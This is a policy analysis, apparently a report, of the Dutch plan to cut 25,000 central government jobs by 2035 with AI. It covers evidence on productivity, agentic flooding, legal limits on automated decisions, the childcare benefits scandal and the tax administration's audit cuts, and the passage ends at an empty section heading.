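Researchers usually make such estimates by dividing each occupation into tasks, judging how much AI could help with each one and adding up the results. The institute used AI in its own analysis, and critics attacked the report for this, according to The Straits Times. Their objection is serious because an AI model's estimate from a task description isn't based on timing anyone doing the task, and any figure it gives for how long an official would need to check the result is only a guess.

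The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, reported almost the same share, saying that AI could "support" up to 41 per cent of tasks, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work*. But AI can support a task and still leave most of the work to the official, for example by correcting the spelling in a report.

Three French government inspectorates were more cautious in *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026). They used a method from the UN's International Labour Organization that rates how exposed jobs are to AI. About one in five French public officials had significant exposure in theory. Half had hardly any, including teachers during lessons and police officers on patrol. The inspectors stressed that these shares do not predict productivity gains.

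The French figures include many teachers, nurses and local officials, whose Dutch counterparts do not work for central government. The share of exposed jobs is therefore probably higher in Dutch central government, where more of the staff do office work.

### Individual use and official adoption

Estimates of what AI could do also assume that government organisations adopt it. The Straits Times reports that in September 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, found that government use of AI "trails the private sector" and that projects "often remain in pilot phases". A pilot can save time for participants, but a ministry cannot base its staffing on a tool that most employees do not have.

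The Dutch government has made some progress with generative AI since then. Its *Government-wide Monitor on Generative AI* (2025) found that the number of applications grew from 8 to 81 in a year, and that 37 of them had reached the implementation phase. Municipalities, which are not part of the plan to cut 25,000 jobs, were ahead in using chatbots and internal assistants.

Many officials use AI without waiting for their employer to adopt it. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,362 public sector workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries, not including the Netherlands. In the EU group, 65 per cent used generative AI, but only 19 per cent said their organisation had adopted AI.

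Across all the countries, 79 per cent of users said generative AI had made them more productive, but only 29 per cent said it had increased what was expected of them. In the EU, Britain and the United States, fewer than 20 per cent reported higher expectations. A plausible explanation is that employees keep most of the time they save, perhaps using it to do the same work more carefully or with less pressure. An employer who does not know about the saved time cannot plan for fewer staff.

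The survey has limits. In March 2025, the researchers surveyed people recruited through an online platform, whose members may use AI more than other workers do. A third of respondents worked in education.

### From hours saved to jobs saved

If AI cut writing time in Dutch central government by 12 per cent, as in the French result, and all staff spent a quarter of their working week writing, it would free 3 per cent of all hours, or the equivalent of 4,800 of 160,000 full-time jobs. The quarter is only an assumption, and a lawyer may spend much more time writing than that, and a prison officer much less.

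It is also easier to save hours than to cut posts. Three per cent of a full-time week is little more than an hour, so it takes about 33 employees to free enough hours for one post, and they must be able to take over each other's work. This is easiest where staff handle similar cases from a shared queue, such as applications. If each case takes less time, fewer people can handle the queue, and the agency can leave a post empty when somebody leaves. But if a ministry has one specialist on fisheries and another on copyright, neither can use a spare hour to do the other's work.

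The result changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Hours freed | Equivalent in full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone saves 12% on writing, and managers can pool all the time | 3% | 4,800 |
| The same, but only half the staff do this much writing | 1.5% | 2,400 |
| Half the staff, and managers can pool only half the time | 0.75% | 1,200 |
| Everyone saves 26 minutes a day, as British users reported, and managers can pool all the time | 5.8% | about 9,200 |

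Faster writing alone would free 25,000 jobs only if it cut writing time by 62.5 per cent, but the cabinet does not expect AI to deliver the whole cut. De Telegraaf's sources linked AI to savings of €1 billion a year, which equals about 7,000 jobs. Freeing that many would require a 17.5 per cent fall in writing time. That is not far above the French result, so even current assistants could conceivably contribute that much. But managers would still have to combine every minute saved into whole jobs, which they cannot do.

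The trials also provide the least evidence about the staff who matter most to the cabinet's plan. The Department for Work and Pensions gave licences to head-office employees but not to front-line staff, such as those in Jobcentres, which help people with work and benefits. In Dutch central government, seven in ten jobs involve carrying out policy. Many of these employees handle large numbers of similar cases, so the time AI saves them is easier to pool, but the British and French results may not apply to them.

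AI can improve a service without reducing the number of people it needs. Cunéo and colleagues describe a French public service programme in which AI-assisted document search helped reduce the average response time from 19 days to three. Much of that reduction may be in the time questions spent waiting, rather than the time officials spent on them. In the town of Plaisir, a chatbot helped reduce the share of missed calls from 55 per cent to 8 per cent. That is good for residents, but some of the calls that now get through may create new work for the town.

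AI also costs money. According to Cunéo and colleagues, investment and operating costs are hard to estimate and often exceed the forecast, while the gains appear only after staff have learned to use the system and developers have adjusted it. A ministry should subtract these costs, including the pay of any extra IT staff, from the pay it saves.

### What agents could add by 2035

The British office trials had ended by early 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. Official evaluations are slow to appear. Britain's Department for Business and Trade published *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), its evaluation of another AI tool, in September 2026, a year and a half after the trial ended. A ministry that relied only on such reports would be judging tools it might no longer buy.

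The French trial is more recent, but it tested the government's own assistant, and 57 per cent of the users surveyed thought other generative AI tools met their needs better. The trial's results may understate what the best commercial models could do, even with the same emails and documents.

More importantly, agents can take over more of the process than assistants can. Suppose an official spends an hour on an application, including 15 minutes writing the decision. An assistant that makes writing 12 per cent faster saves less than two minutes. An agent could also collect the records, compare them with the rules and prepare the decision. If the official then needs 20 minutes to check everything, the agent has saved 40 minutes. The saving depends mainly on how much checking the work needs, which depends partly on the law.

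There is little direct evidence from government of savings this large. According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, one tool in early testing took less than a minute to do a task that takes one to two hours by hand. This may be a major improvement for that task, but the total saving also depends on how often the task occurs and how much work remains before and after it.

In Britain, AI tools in the probation service have summarised more than 150,000 meetings, according to the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026). That is far more than a small pilot, but summarising a meeting is one step in a probation officer's work, and we can't tell from the number of meetings how many hours the officers saved.

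*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) says there is no precedent for using AI agents more comprehensively in government. The researchers still think agents could greatly increase the number of cases an organisation handles, because government rules and procedures are usually written down, which gives agents clear instructions, and because agents do increasingly well in tests of similar office work. They also caution that agents remain difficult to evaluate on government tasks.

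The UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* proposes testing AI agents for national public services from 2027. The agents would fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments for the public. This would save citizens time but could increase the number of applications officials receive.

The cabinet's target is more realistic than a single trial suggests, because agencies have nine years, until 2035, to meet it. ChatGPT appeared only four years before the October letter, and the plan runs for more than twice that long. By 2035, agencies could replace old systems and redesign whole procedures around AI agents, instead of giving each employee a chatbot.

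Past productivity growth is a reason for caution. According to Esnaashari and colleagues, British public service productivity grew by only 0.2 per cent a year from 1997 to 2019, despite two decades of digital programmes. The Dutch plan needs about 1.9 per cent a year if the amount of work stays the same. At the British rate, the Netherlands would free about 2,800 jobs in nine years. The British figure includes sectors such as health and education, and earlier software could not read a letter or draft a reply, so AI may well do better, but the plan requires about nine times the British rate.

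### Agentic flooding

AI can also create more work for government. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan use the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI and strains a government service. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents. In almost all their cases, people had a chatbot write the text and submitted it themselves.

The researchers looked for examples in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including benefits, taxes and justice. They first had an AI model with web search list services that might be affected, which produced 2,288 candidates. AI models then researched most of these and reviewed the results. A case had to meet three conditions:

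- There was a plausible way in which AI made it easier to submit a request.
- Demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- An official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

Schmitz checked the cases himself before including them, which left 84 in 11 countries, fewer than one in twenty of the original candidates. Government officials had blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources had in the other 26.

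Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55 per cent more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The study's Dutch example is objections to the property valuations that municipalities use for local taxes. Schmitz and colleagues count it among the more severe cases.

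A claim with little merit can still create work, because adjudicators have to read through it to find the parts that matter. In New Zealand, a tenant used AI to file a $40,000 claim over problems such as unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer, and the tribunal awarded $80, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*.

The study shows that flooding probably occurs in many places, but not how common it is or how much of the increase AI caused. The researchers searched only for positive cases. Only 25 of the 84 had figures over time, and some increases began before ChatGPT existed, so officials may have blamed AI for growth that had other causes. But they can also easily miss AI use in short forms, because the answers look like anyone else's. The strain so far has mostly been moderate.

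Services are most at risk when a successful request is worth a lot of money and the effort of applying used to discourage people. Courts and tax administrations fit this description. The Dutch tax administration is also one of the agencies where the cabinet hopes to save work with AI.

Governments can respond by discouraging requests or by handling more of them. The quickest measures are fees, limits on the number of requests and compulsory appointments. Australia considered bringing back fees for requests for government information, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. But Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers mostly deter people who are poor or less skilled with computers, including those with a valid claim. A fee also doesn't shorten the requests that still arrive. Lower benefits or stricter conditions would discourage applications,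 but they usually require a political decision and may conflict with aims such as reducing poverty.

Increasing capacity avoids many of these problems but takes longer. A service can replace free text with structured forms, check people's identity digitally or pay a benefit without an application. *When AI floods government services*, from TNO Vector at the Dutch research institute TNO, explains that paying without an application removes the filing altogether. This also fits the Dutch cabinet's aim of giving people what they are entitled to without their asking. Officials can also use AI to process the requests. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases, nearly always for a single step, such as detecting forged medical certificates.

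Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments start by checking which services are vulnerable, adding digital identity to the most exposed ones and finding out which countermeasures the law allows. They expect most governments to be able to stop a surge, but fear that unprepared ones will resort to fees and other barriers.

If people use AI to submit more cases, the extra work could cancel much of the saving. An agency that spends 10 per cent less time on each case but receives 10 per cent more cases still needs 99 per cent of its staff. The Straits Times quotes Marieke Blom, chief economist of the Dutch bank ING, as saying that AI can reduce the number of people working in government but can also create new needs when people use agents to file complaints. The Dutch plan increases this risk by cutting jobs before services are redesigned. Redesigning a service can take years, and an agency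 that loses staff in the meantime may have little choice but to make applying harder.

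## Which government decisions may not be left to AI?

Dutch government organisations may not let a computer alone make a decision that seriously affects someone if the decision is based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about that person. They may automate decisions that follow from fixed rules, but must still give reasons and let people object. AI can therefore prepare many more decisions than it can make, and the saving in staff depends largely on how much checking staff still have to do.

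### Article 22 of the GDPR

The main limit comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects for a person or affect that person in a similarly serious way. Refusing a benefit or imposing a fine has legal effects. Countries can make exceptions by law if they protect people's rights in other ways.

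The Dutch exception is in article 40 of the act that implements the GDPR (UAVG). It allows automated decisions that an organisation needs to take to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task. It does not cover decisions based solely on profiling, as Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) explains.

| What the computer does | Is it allowed? |
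|---|---|
| Calculates child benefit from the number of children and their ages | Yes, without an official |
| Predicts which parents may be committing fraud, after which an official examines their cases | Yes, under conditions |
| Predicts which parents may be committing fraud and stops their benefit | No |

Lawyers disagreed for some time about the middle row. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The Dutch state's lawyer thought that risk selection at the tax administration probably counted as automated decision-making too, according to *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025). Under that reading, many existing tools would have required a new law.

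The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, took a more permissive view in October 2024. It advised that an agency needs no special law if the software only picks the cases that officials will examine. The agency then has to meet five conditions:

- It looks for possible discrimination beforehand and deals with it.
- It repeats that test periodically.
- Legal effects follow only after meaningful human intervention.
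- The selection has no other serious effects on the person.
- The person can find out about the selection if a decision follows.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had not investigated any agency for this advice, so it left open whether they met the conditions.

### Reasons and objections

The General Administrative Law Act (Algemene wet bestuursrecht, or Awb) applies whether an official or a computer makes the decision. Under article 3:46, a decision must rest on sound reasons. The agency must explain which facts and rules led to the outcome, not just that the computer gave a high score, so that the person can judge whether to object.

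The highest administrative court applied this principle to software in 2017 and 2018, in cases about AERIUS, a program that calculates nitrogen pollution. It required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculations so that people could challenge them. Meeting this requirement is harder with a large AI model, because its developers often cannot say exactly why it produced a particular answer.

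Legal scholars have proposed adding a duty to article 3:46 that would require agencies that used an algorithm to explain in plain language which data and decision rules they used. Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) described broad support for more openness in the 16 consultation responses, but did not yet commit the cabinet to the proposed wording. Van der Burg promised parliament an update in October 2026.

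Somebody who disagrees with a decision can usually file an objection with the organisation that made it. The organisation must then reconsider the whole decision and normally offer the person a hearing. At least one person who did not help prepare the original decision must be involved in the hearing. The organisation can skip the hearing in some cases, for instance when an objection plainly has no chance, and in tax cases the taxpayer has to ask for one. The organisation normally has six weeks to decide on the objection, or twelve with an advisory committee, and can extend the deadline.

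### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Agencies may use such systems, but they must have trained staff with the authority to oversee them. They must also keep the systems' logs and tell people when AI played a part in a decision about them.

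The EU postponed these duties through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The high-risk duties for benefits and public services now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys, they start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

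From December 2027, before public bodies start using certain high-risk systems, they must also assess how these could affect people's fundamental rights (Gemeente.nu, *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan*, 2026). The AP has told organisations to start preparing now (Monterie, *AP waarschuwt*, 2026). An agency could introduce a system before the new duties apply, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR and the Awb.

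The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, which agencies already use for many decisions. Its high-risk category for benefits and services does not mention tax collection, and its preamble keeps AI for ordinary tax procedures out of the high-risk category for law enforcement. A system that checks claims for childcare benefit would therefore face stricter rules than one that checks tax returns, although the same kind of mistake could harm people in both cases.

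### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch caution about automated government comes largely from the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire). For years the tax administration wrongly accused parents of fraud or demanded back far more than they owed. By 2025 almost 70,000 parents had asked the government to review their cases, and it had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many had fallen deep into debt, and some had lost their homes.

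From 2013 the tax administration used a model that gave applications for childcare benefit a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) concluded that the tax administration's working methods between January 2014 and May 2018 had been partly discriminatory and unlawful, Computable reported. The model made some parents more likely to be checked because of their nationality, but it did not set the amount they had to repay.

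Parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to pay part of the costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their whole share, officials took the law to mean that they had no right to any benefit for that year. A parent who had received €10,000 and failed to pay €500 of their own share could therefore have to repay all €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

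Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. They refused many parents an affordable repayment plan by labelling their mistakes as intent or gross negligence. These decisions would have harmed families even without the model. Under milder rules, a biased model would still have led to unfair checks, but not to such large debts.

Article 22's requirement of human involvement would not by itself have prevented the scandal, because officials already handled the selected cases. They could see that an application had a high score but not why, and they believed the rules gave them little room to correct an unreasonable outcome.

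In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that parents had suffered "ongekend onrecht" (unprecedented injustice), and blamed the tax administration, the cabinet, parliament and the courts. The third cabinet of Mark Rutte resigned in January 2021. The government promised victims at least €30,000 each, and parliament changed the benefits law so that officials could consider hardship and proportionality. The government separated the benefits service from the tax administration, which stopped using the model. The AP later fined the tax administration.

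### The tax administration's tools in 2026

Six years after the AP's report on the childcare checks, the tax administration still could not show that its current selection tools were lawful. The AP put it under special supervision in 2024 and published its findings on 11 November 2026. The tax administration did not meet the requirements on ten of the twelve points the AP checked, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). It did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection and could not show meaningful human intervention.

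In a June letter from the Ministerie van BZK, Van der Burg told parliament that in the practice researchers examined, there was always meaningful human intervention between a risk selection and a decision. But Drouen and colleagues based their study on what the agencies told them. They received complete answers from 36 of 86 organisations, held group discussions with 11 and did not test how officials used the tools. Some of the agencies were still working out which tools they had.

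The finding by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) means that the tax administration lacks the evidence to rule out that its officials approve the software's suggestions without looking. It does not prove that they do. In *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, an annex to a letter of February 2026, the AP explained that it expects an official to have all the relevant information and enough training to understand roughly how the tool selects cases. The official must also be able to consider individual circumstances and change the outcome.

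In its *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) accepted that the tax administration needs automated risk selection and called the administration's improvement plan a solid basis. The tax administration aims to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026 and will repair any faults afterwards. The AP warned that delays could lead to heavier enforcement. In November, a spokesperson for the tax administration told ANP that it would need several more years to get data protection in order everywhere.

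Some of the work is legally difficult as well as slow. To check whether a tool selects people of a certain ethnic background more often, an agency may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The AP now accepts that the tax administration may use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, as Monterie (2026) reported in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*.

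The tests also need lawyers, technical specialists and ethicists. The tax administration told the data protection authority (AP) that it would have to hire some of them from outside, but the cabinet wants ministries to spend less on contractors. The AP's own budget will fall by €3.1 million in 2027, to €56.8 million, according to Monterie's *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (2026). Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom asked the AP's new chair for more enforcement in their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026).

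### An assistant that drafts a letter

An official may use AI to draft a letter, as long as the official decides what it says. The official need only check a reply to a general question for mistakes, but must do much more for a letter refusing a permit, because it has to give the real reasons for the refusal. AI can write a convincing reason that played no part in the decision, and an official who leaves it in gives the applicant the wrong grounds to challenge.

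This use leaves officials with nearly all the work that comes before the writing, such as gathering facts and applying the rules. It also creates some new administrative work. *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo* (Hartholt, 2026) reports that conversations with ChatGPT or Copilot can become public under the Open Government Act, and that deleting them can have legal consequences. Government organisations still lack practical guidelines on this.

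Even so, drafting letters is the easiest of the three uses to introduce, because the law hardly restricts it as long as the official stays in charge and protects personal data. An assistant that also sends the letter and changes the file would be riskier. The government warned in an answer to MPs (Tweede Kamer, 2026) that it can become unclear who is responsible for what an autonomous assistant does.

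### A system that picks tax returns for checking

Risk selection can save officials a lot of work. Suppose, for example, that 2,000 of 100,000 tax returns contain an error and officials have time to check 5,000. If they choose at random, they will find about 100 errors. If software selects 5,000 returns of which one in five is wrong, they will find 1,000.

The tax administration already gets most of that gain from its existing software. If AI raised the share of selected returns that contain an error from 20 to 25 per cent, officials could find the same 1,000 errors with 4,000 checks instead of 5,000, saving a fifth of the checking time. Testing the AI for discrimination would take up part of the time saved.

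An official must still examine each tax return that the software flags as suspicious and be free to conclude that nothing is wrong with it. The tax administration cannot save that time by letting the software correct these returns, because that would be a decision based on profiling. It can process the other returns automatically if that only requires applying tax rules to the figures.

Selection can cause harm even when every check is fair. Drouen and colleagues could not rule out that older tools repeatedly pick the same people. Someone who has to send in receipts every year while their neighbours never do may be seriously affected. The AP pays special attention to extra checks on vulnerable groups.

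### A system that decides an objection

Government organisations have the least room to fully automate decisions on objections. The right to object is one of the main protections for people who receive an automated decision, and it would offer little protection if a similar system also judged the objection. Article 40 of the UAVG might allow a fully automated decision on a simple dispute without profiling, but the organisation would still have to reconsider the case and hold a hearing where the law requires one. In practice, it needs an official who can listen to the objector and overturn the decision.

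AI can help that official prepare. Suppose an objection now takes six hours:

| Task | Hours now | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file and finding similar cases | 2 | 1 |
| Hearing the objector | 1 | 1 |
| Weighing the arguments | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Writing the decision | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

If these assumed hours are right, AI could save a third of the work without taking over the hearing or the judgement, and the same staff could handle 50 per cent more objections. A surge as large as the one at some German social courts would use up the whole saving.

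A system that proposed decisions on benefits would probably also count as high-risk under the AI Act. Officials would save much more time if they approved each proposal in a few minutes, but it would be hard to show that this was meaningful intervention.

### When caution causes delay

Too much caution can also harm people. A parent who waits months for a benefit may have to borrow money for the rent, and a business without a permit cannot start work. The Ministerie van BZK says selection tools are essential to the speed and quality of service at organisations that handle very large numbers of applications. In its response to the AP's 2024 advice, published by the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet noted that the AP also considers risk selection indispensable for many government processes.

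After treating so many parents unfairly in the childcare benefits scandal, the government wanted to treat each victim carefully, but many then waited years for officials to review their cases and assess their losses.

Unclear rules make the delays worse, because officials who do not know what the law allows may prefer to do nothing. In June 2026, Van den Berg, an MP for the opposition party JA21, asked for guidance on the GDPR to make ministries less hesitant to act, according to *Toezegging inzake handelingskader AVG* (2026). That exchange was mainly about data leaks, but the association of municipalities made a similar point about algorithms when it asked for clear limits instead of general principles that agencies and courts have to work out case by case.

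This argument supports clearer rules and faster tests more than it supports removing human checks. The law already allows an agency to approve simple applications automatically, which helps most applicants who are waiting. The agency can send doubtful cases and possible refusals to an official. Automatic approvals would save staff time, but the agency would need to keep enough experienced people for the difficult cases.

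## What could happen to public services and to the staff?

Central government can probably cut 25,000 jobs by 2035 mostly by not replacing people who retire or resign. Forced redundancies remain possible, especially at the ministries with the largest cuts. The effect on services depends on which jobs disappear. If the tax administration employs fewer auditors, it could lose more in tax than it saves on pay. Several other agencies already struggle to do their work.

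### Retirement and other departures

The plan implies a net loss of about 2,800 jobs a year over nine years, which is fewer than the number of people who leave anyway. PwC forecasts that executive agencies will need 55,000 recruits by 2032 to replace leavers, or about 6,000 a year counted from 2023. The forecast may include bodies outside central government, such as UWV, but it excludes staff who leave ministries and inspectorates.

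Many staff are also likely to leave because of their age. In the late 2010s about 34 per cent of central government employees were in their fifties. Central government had roughly 114,000 full-time jobs in 2018, so this group held nearly 39,000 of them. They reach the state pension age of about 67 between 2025 and 2036, which would mean almost 4,000 retirements a year. This estimate is rough because some of them have already left and ministries have since hired others of the same age.

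The first years will be harder than average, because about 70 per cent of the savings are due by 2030. If job cuts keep pace with the savings, about 17,500 jobs will go between 2027 and 2030, or 4,400 a year. With 6,000 people leaving each year, central government could replace only about one in four. In 2025 it replaced everybody who left and added 3,000 jobs.

The coalition party VVD prefers to cut jobs through natural departures. In *Een overheid die doet wat nodig is*, Erkens (2025) proposed shrinking the government where possible, with attention to natural departures and to keeping crucial knowledge. These two aims can conflict, because a ministry does not choose who retires, and the person who leaves may be the only one who understands an old IT system.

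### Hiring less and moving staff

A hiring stop would be the fastest way to turn departures into job cuts. The Schoof cabinet decided against one for all of central government because it expected many people to leave anyway. Ministries had to consider whether they needed to advertise a job outside government, and preferably fill it with someone from their own or another ministry.

For an average cut, a temporary stop would be enough. For the largest cuts it would not. Suppose that 5 per cent of a ministry's staff leave every year and the ministry hires nobody:

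| Reduction in staff | Where the percentage comes from | Years without hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Central government as a whole | 3.4 |
| 30% | Staff budgets of Education and of Economic Affairs | 7.0 |
| 36% | Staff budget of the Interior | 8.7 |
| 45% | Highest figure in press reports | 11.7 |

Even if these ministries lose a smaller share of their jobs than of their money, no ministry can go seven years without hiring. A ministry that tried would have hardly any young staff left and could not replace a security specialist or a lawyer who resigned.

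Moving staff between ministries helps with this problem. If an official whose work has ended takes over the post of someone who has retired, the government cuts one job and keeps an experienced employee. This works best for general office jobs. An employee in pay scale 6 who answers the telephone cannot simply fill a vacancy for a data specialist. In the late 2010s, central government was already replacing jobs in scales 5 to 9 with jobs in scales 10 to 13, which usually require more education.

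Ministries can also let contractors go, to whom they have no obligations as an employer, but that does not count towards the 25,000.

In *Nullijn schaadt uitvoeringsorganisaties Rijksoverheid*, Kram (2026) argued that the Schoof cabinet's pay freeze for 2026 harms the executive agencies. Kram is a policy adviser at the trade union FNV, so he has an interest in higher pay, but a pay freeze may indeed speed up departures, especially among people whose skills are in demand elsewhere, because they can leave most easily.

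### Dismissal

If too few people leave or move, a ministry can dismiss staff, but this takes time. The collective agreement for central government requires employers to first help people whose jobs disappear find other work, inside or outside government, a process known as "van werk naar werk" (from work to work). Most civil servants have come under ordinary employment law since 2020, so a ministry generally needs permission from UWV to make somebody redundant. UWV would therefore have to handle other organisations' redundancies while reducing its own workforce.

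Dismissal also saves little at first. The ministry keeps paying an employee while it helps them look for work, and government employers pay for their former staff's unemployment benefit themselves.

Dutch law normally spreads redundancies across age groups among employees with interchangeable jobs, and within each group the most recent recruits lose their jobs first. A ministry therefore cannot simply choose the people it needs least. If it has just put its IT contractors on the payroll, as the cabinet wants, it could lose them again.

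The Ministerie van BZK warned of "sharp choices" in its May letter on the savings and gave no guarantee against forced redundancies. The overall numbers make mass dismissals unlikely. Redundancies are more likely at a small ministry with a cut of 30 per cent or more, or where the cabinet ends a whole task and the staff have skills that nobody else in government needs.

### The cut at the tax administration

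Kram and Box, citing the 2027 budget, report that the tax administration will have about €600 million a year less from 2031 than in 2026, a cut of 18 per cent. These figures imply a 2026 budget of about €3.3 billion. That is plausible, because the tax administration employs most of the Ministry of Finance's 40,388 full-time staff, and at €91,000 a job the whole ministry's staff would cost €3.7 billion.

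The day after the October letter, Van Brenk (2026), an MP for the opposition party 50PLUS, asked the cabinet in *Een bezuiniging op de belastingdienst van 440 miljoen euro* whether it agreed that the cut could reduce government revenue. She used a lower amount for the cut, €440 million, which would be about 13 per cent of the same budget. The two amounts may refer to different years, or the lower one may leave out part of the savings.

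The tax administration has faced a similar cut before. In 2007 it had to save €315 million, or 13.8 per cent of its budget. The government had chosen the measures in 2002 and 2003 and tried to limit the effect on taxpayers. It saved €53 million of this by not compensating the tax administration for higher prices. In 2013 the Court of Audit warned that successive cuts could make the tax administration less efficient, especially since it had also taken on paying benefits and collecting social insurance contributions.

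Older research also suggests that the tax administration had less money to spare than its counterparts abroad. Nextens, a Dutch provider of tax information and software, reports that the Dutch administration's budget rose by 5 per cent before inflation, while the budgets of tax authorities in 24 other OECD countries rose by 37 per cent on average. Their workload grew by 73 per cent and the Dutch administration's by 67 per cent, so workload explains little of the difference. The comparison goes back to 2005 and does not show how much the administration could save today.

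### Could chatbots deliver the saving?

Kram and Box tested Van der Burg's idea of replacing some of the tax administration's telephone lines with a chatbot against staffing figures. A tax helpline employee in pay scale 6 costs an average of €59,000 a year, so saving €600 million would require cutting about 10,000 of these jobs, but the customer department has only 2,133 people.

The arithmetic is right. If chatbots replaced all 2,133 people, the tax administration would save about €126 million, a fifth of the total. But Van der Burg had not said that chatbots would deliver the whole saving, and he also wants to use AI to check tax returns. The calculation also leaves out savings on contractors, IT and offices. And it uses the cost of a fairly low-paid job, which makes the number of jobs look larger:

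| Cost per job | Jobs for €600 million | Jobs for €440 million |
|---|---|---|
| €59,000 (telephone staff) | 10,200 | 7,500 |
| €91,000 (average civil servant) | 6,600 | 4,800 |
| €140,000 (the whole plan's average, with contractors, offices and IT) | 4,300 | 3,100 |

Kram and Box conclude that the tax administration will have to cut deeply into the staff who check tax returns. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Even its lowest figure for job cuts is larger than the entire staff of the customer department, so other departments must shrink too, but not all of them have to be departments that check returns. The directorate for private individuals, one of the largest, has 3,126 employees. It may be able to work more efficiently, but first needs an intensive programme of change to clear its backlogs.

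### Why fewer audits can cost money

In a company audit (boekenonderzoek), an official compares a business's accounts with its tax return. If the business has declared too little, it has to pay the difference. Auditors therefore bring in money, so losing one saves money only if their audits would have raised less than the auditor costs to employ.

The yield is far above that level in the available Dutch figures. Kram and Box put it at €1,000 to €3,600 per hour of audit work. They also write that the number of company audits fell from 28,000 in 2016 to 8,000 because of staff shortages. For both figures they rely on LinkedIn posts by Jasper Graaff, a former chair of the tax administration's expert group on debt collection. He knows the organisation well, but he is also a public critic of the cuts, and published official figures would be stronger evidence.

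Suppose an auditor costs €100,000 a year and spends 1,000 hours on audits. At the lower figure of €1,000 an hour, those audits bring in €1 million in tax a year. Losing 600 auditors would then save €60 million in pay but cost €600 million in tax, as much as the whole cut is meant to save. Those 600 would be less than a tenth of the 6,600 jobs in the table above.

The real loss would probably be smaller. The tax administration presumably audits the most suspicious companies first, so the audits it dropped would yield less than the average. Some companies also go bankrupt before they pay, and others win their case on objection. But cutting an auditor would still lose the state money unless the yield fell to €100 an hour, a tenth of the lower estimate. The estimate also leaves out the tax that businesses pay correctly because they expect a check.

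In the United States, about a third of the federal tax service's auditors were dismissed in 2025 under DOGE, the government's cost-cutting programme. Revenue from audits then fell by $3.5 billion, according to Kram and Box. They also cite a calculation by the Budget Lab at Yale University that every dollar spent on audits brings in seven. The timing suggests that the dismissals caused much of the fall, but a few very large cases can also change audit revenue from year to year. Audits of big companies can take years, so part of the loss may still be to come.

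The Netherlands has more time than the American tax service had, so it can cut other jobs first and keep its auditors, or even hire more. AI strengthens the case for doing so, because each audit will yield more if software gets better at finding suspicious companies. Digital checks can replace people more easily on simple returns, where the tax administration already has the figures from employers and banks. Emeritus professor Frits van der Meer told EenVandaag that much of the work depends on direct contact with people and businesses, which AI handles less well.

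However, the cabinet's savings target gives a minister little reason to protect auditors, because it covers running costs but not lost tax revenue. The tax administration could meet its target in full even if the cuts lost the treasury more in tax than they saved.

The loss might also go unnoticed. In *De Belastingdienst laat miljarden liggen, maar het kabinet bezuinigt*, an opinion article for Joop, Kerstholt points out that the government's annual audit for 2025 found that there was too little insight into the risk of missed tax revenue. He adds that such findings do not prove that the tax administration as a whole is failing. Joop also reports that the tax administration often has too few staff to collect all the tax that people already owe.

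### UWV, the inspectorates and Rijkswaterstaat

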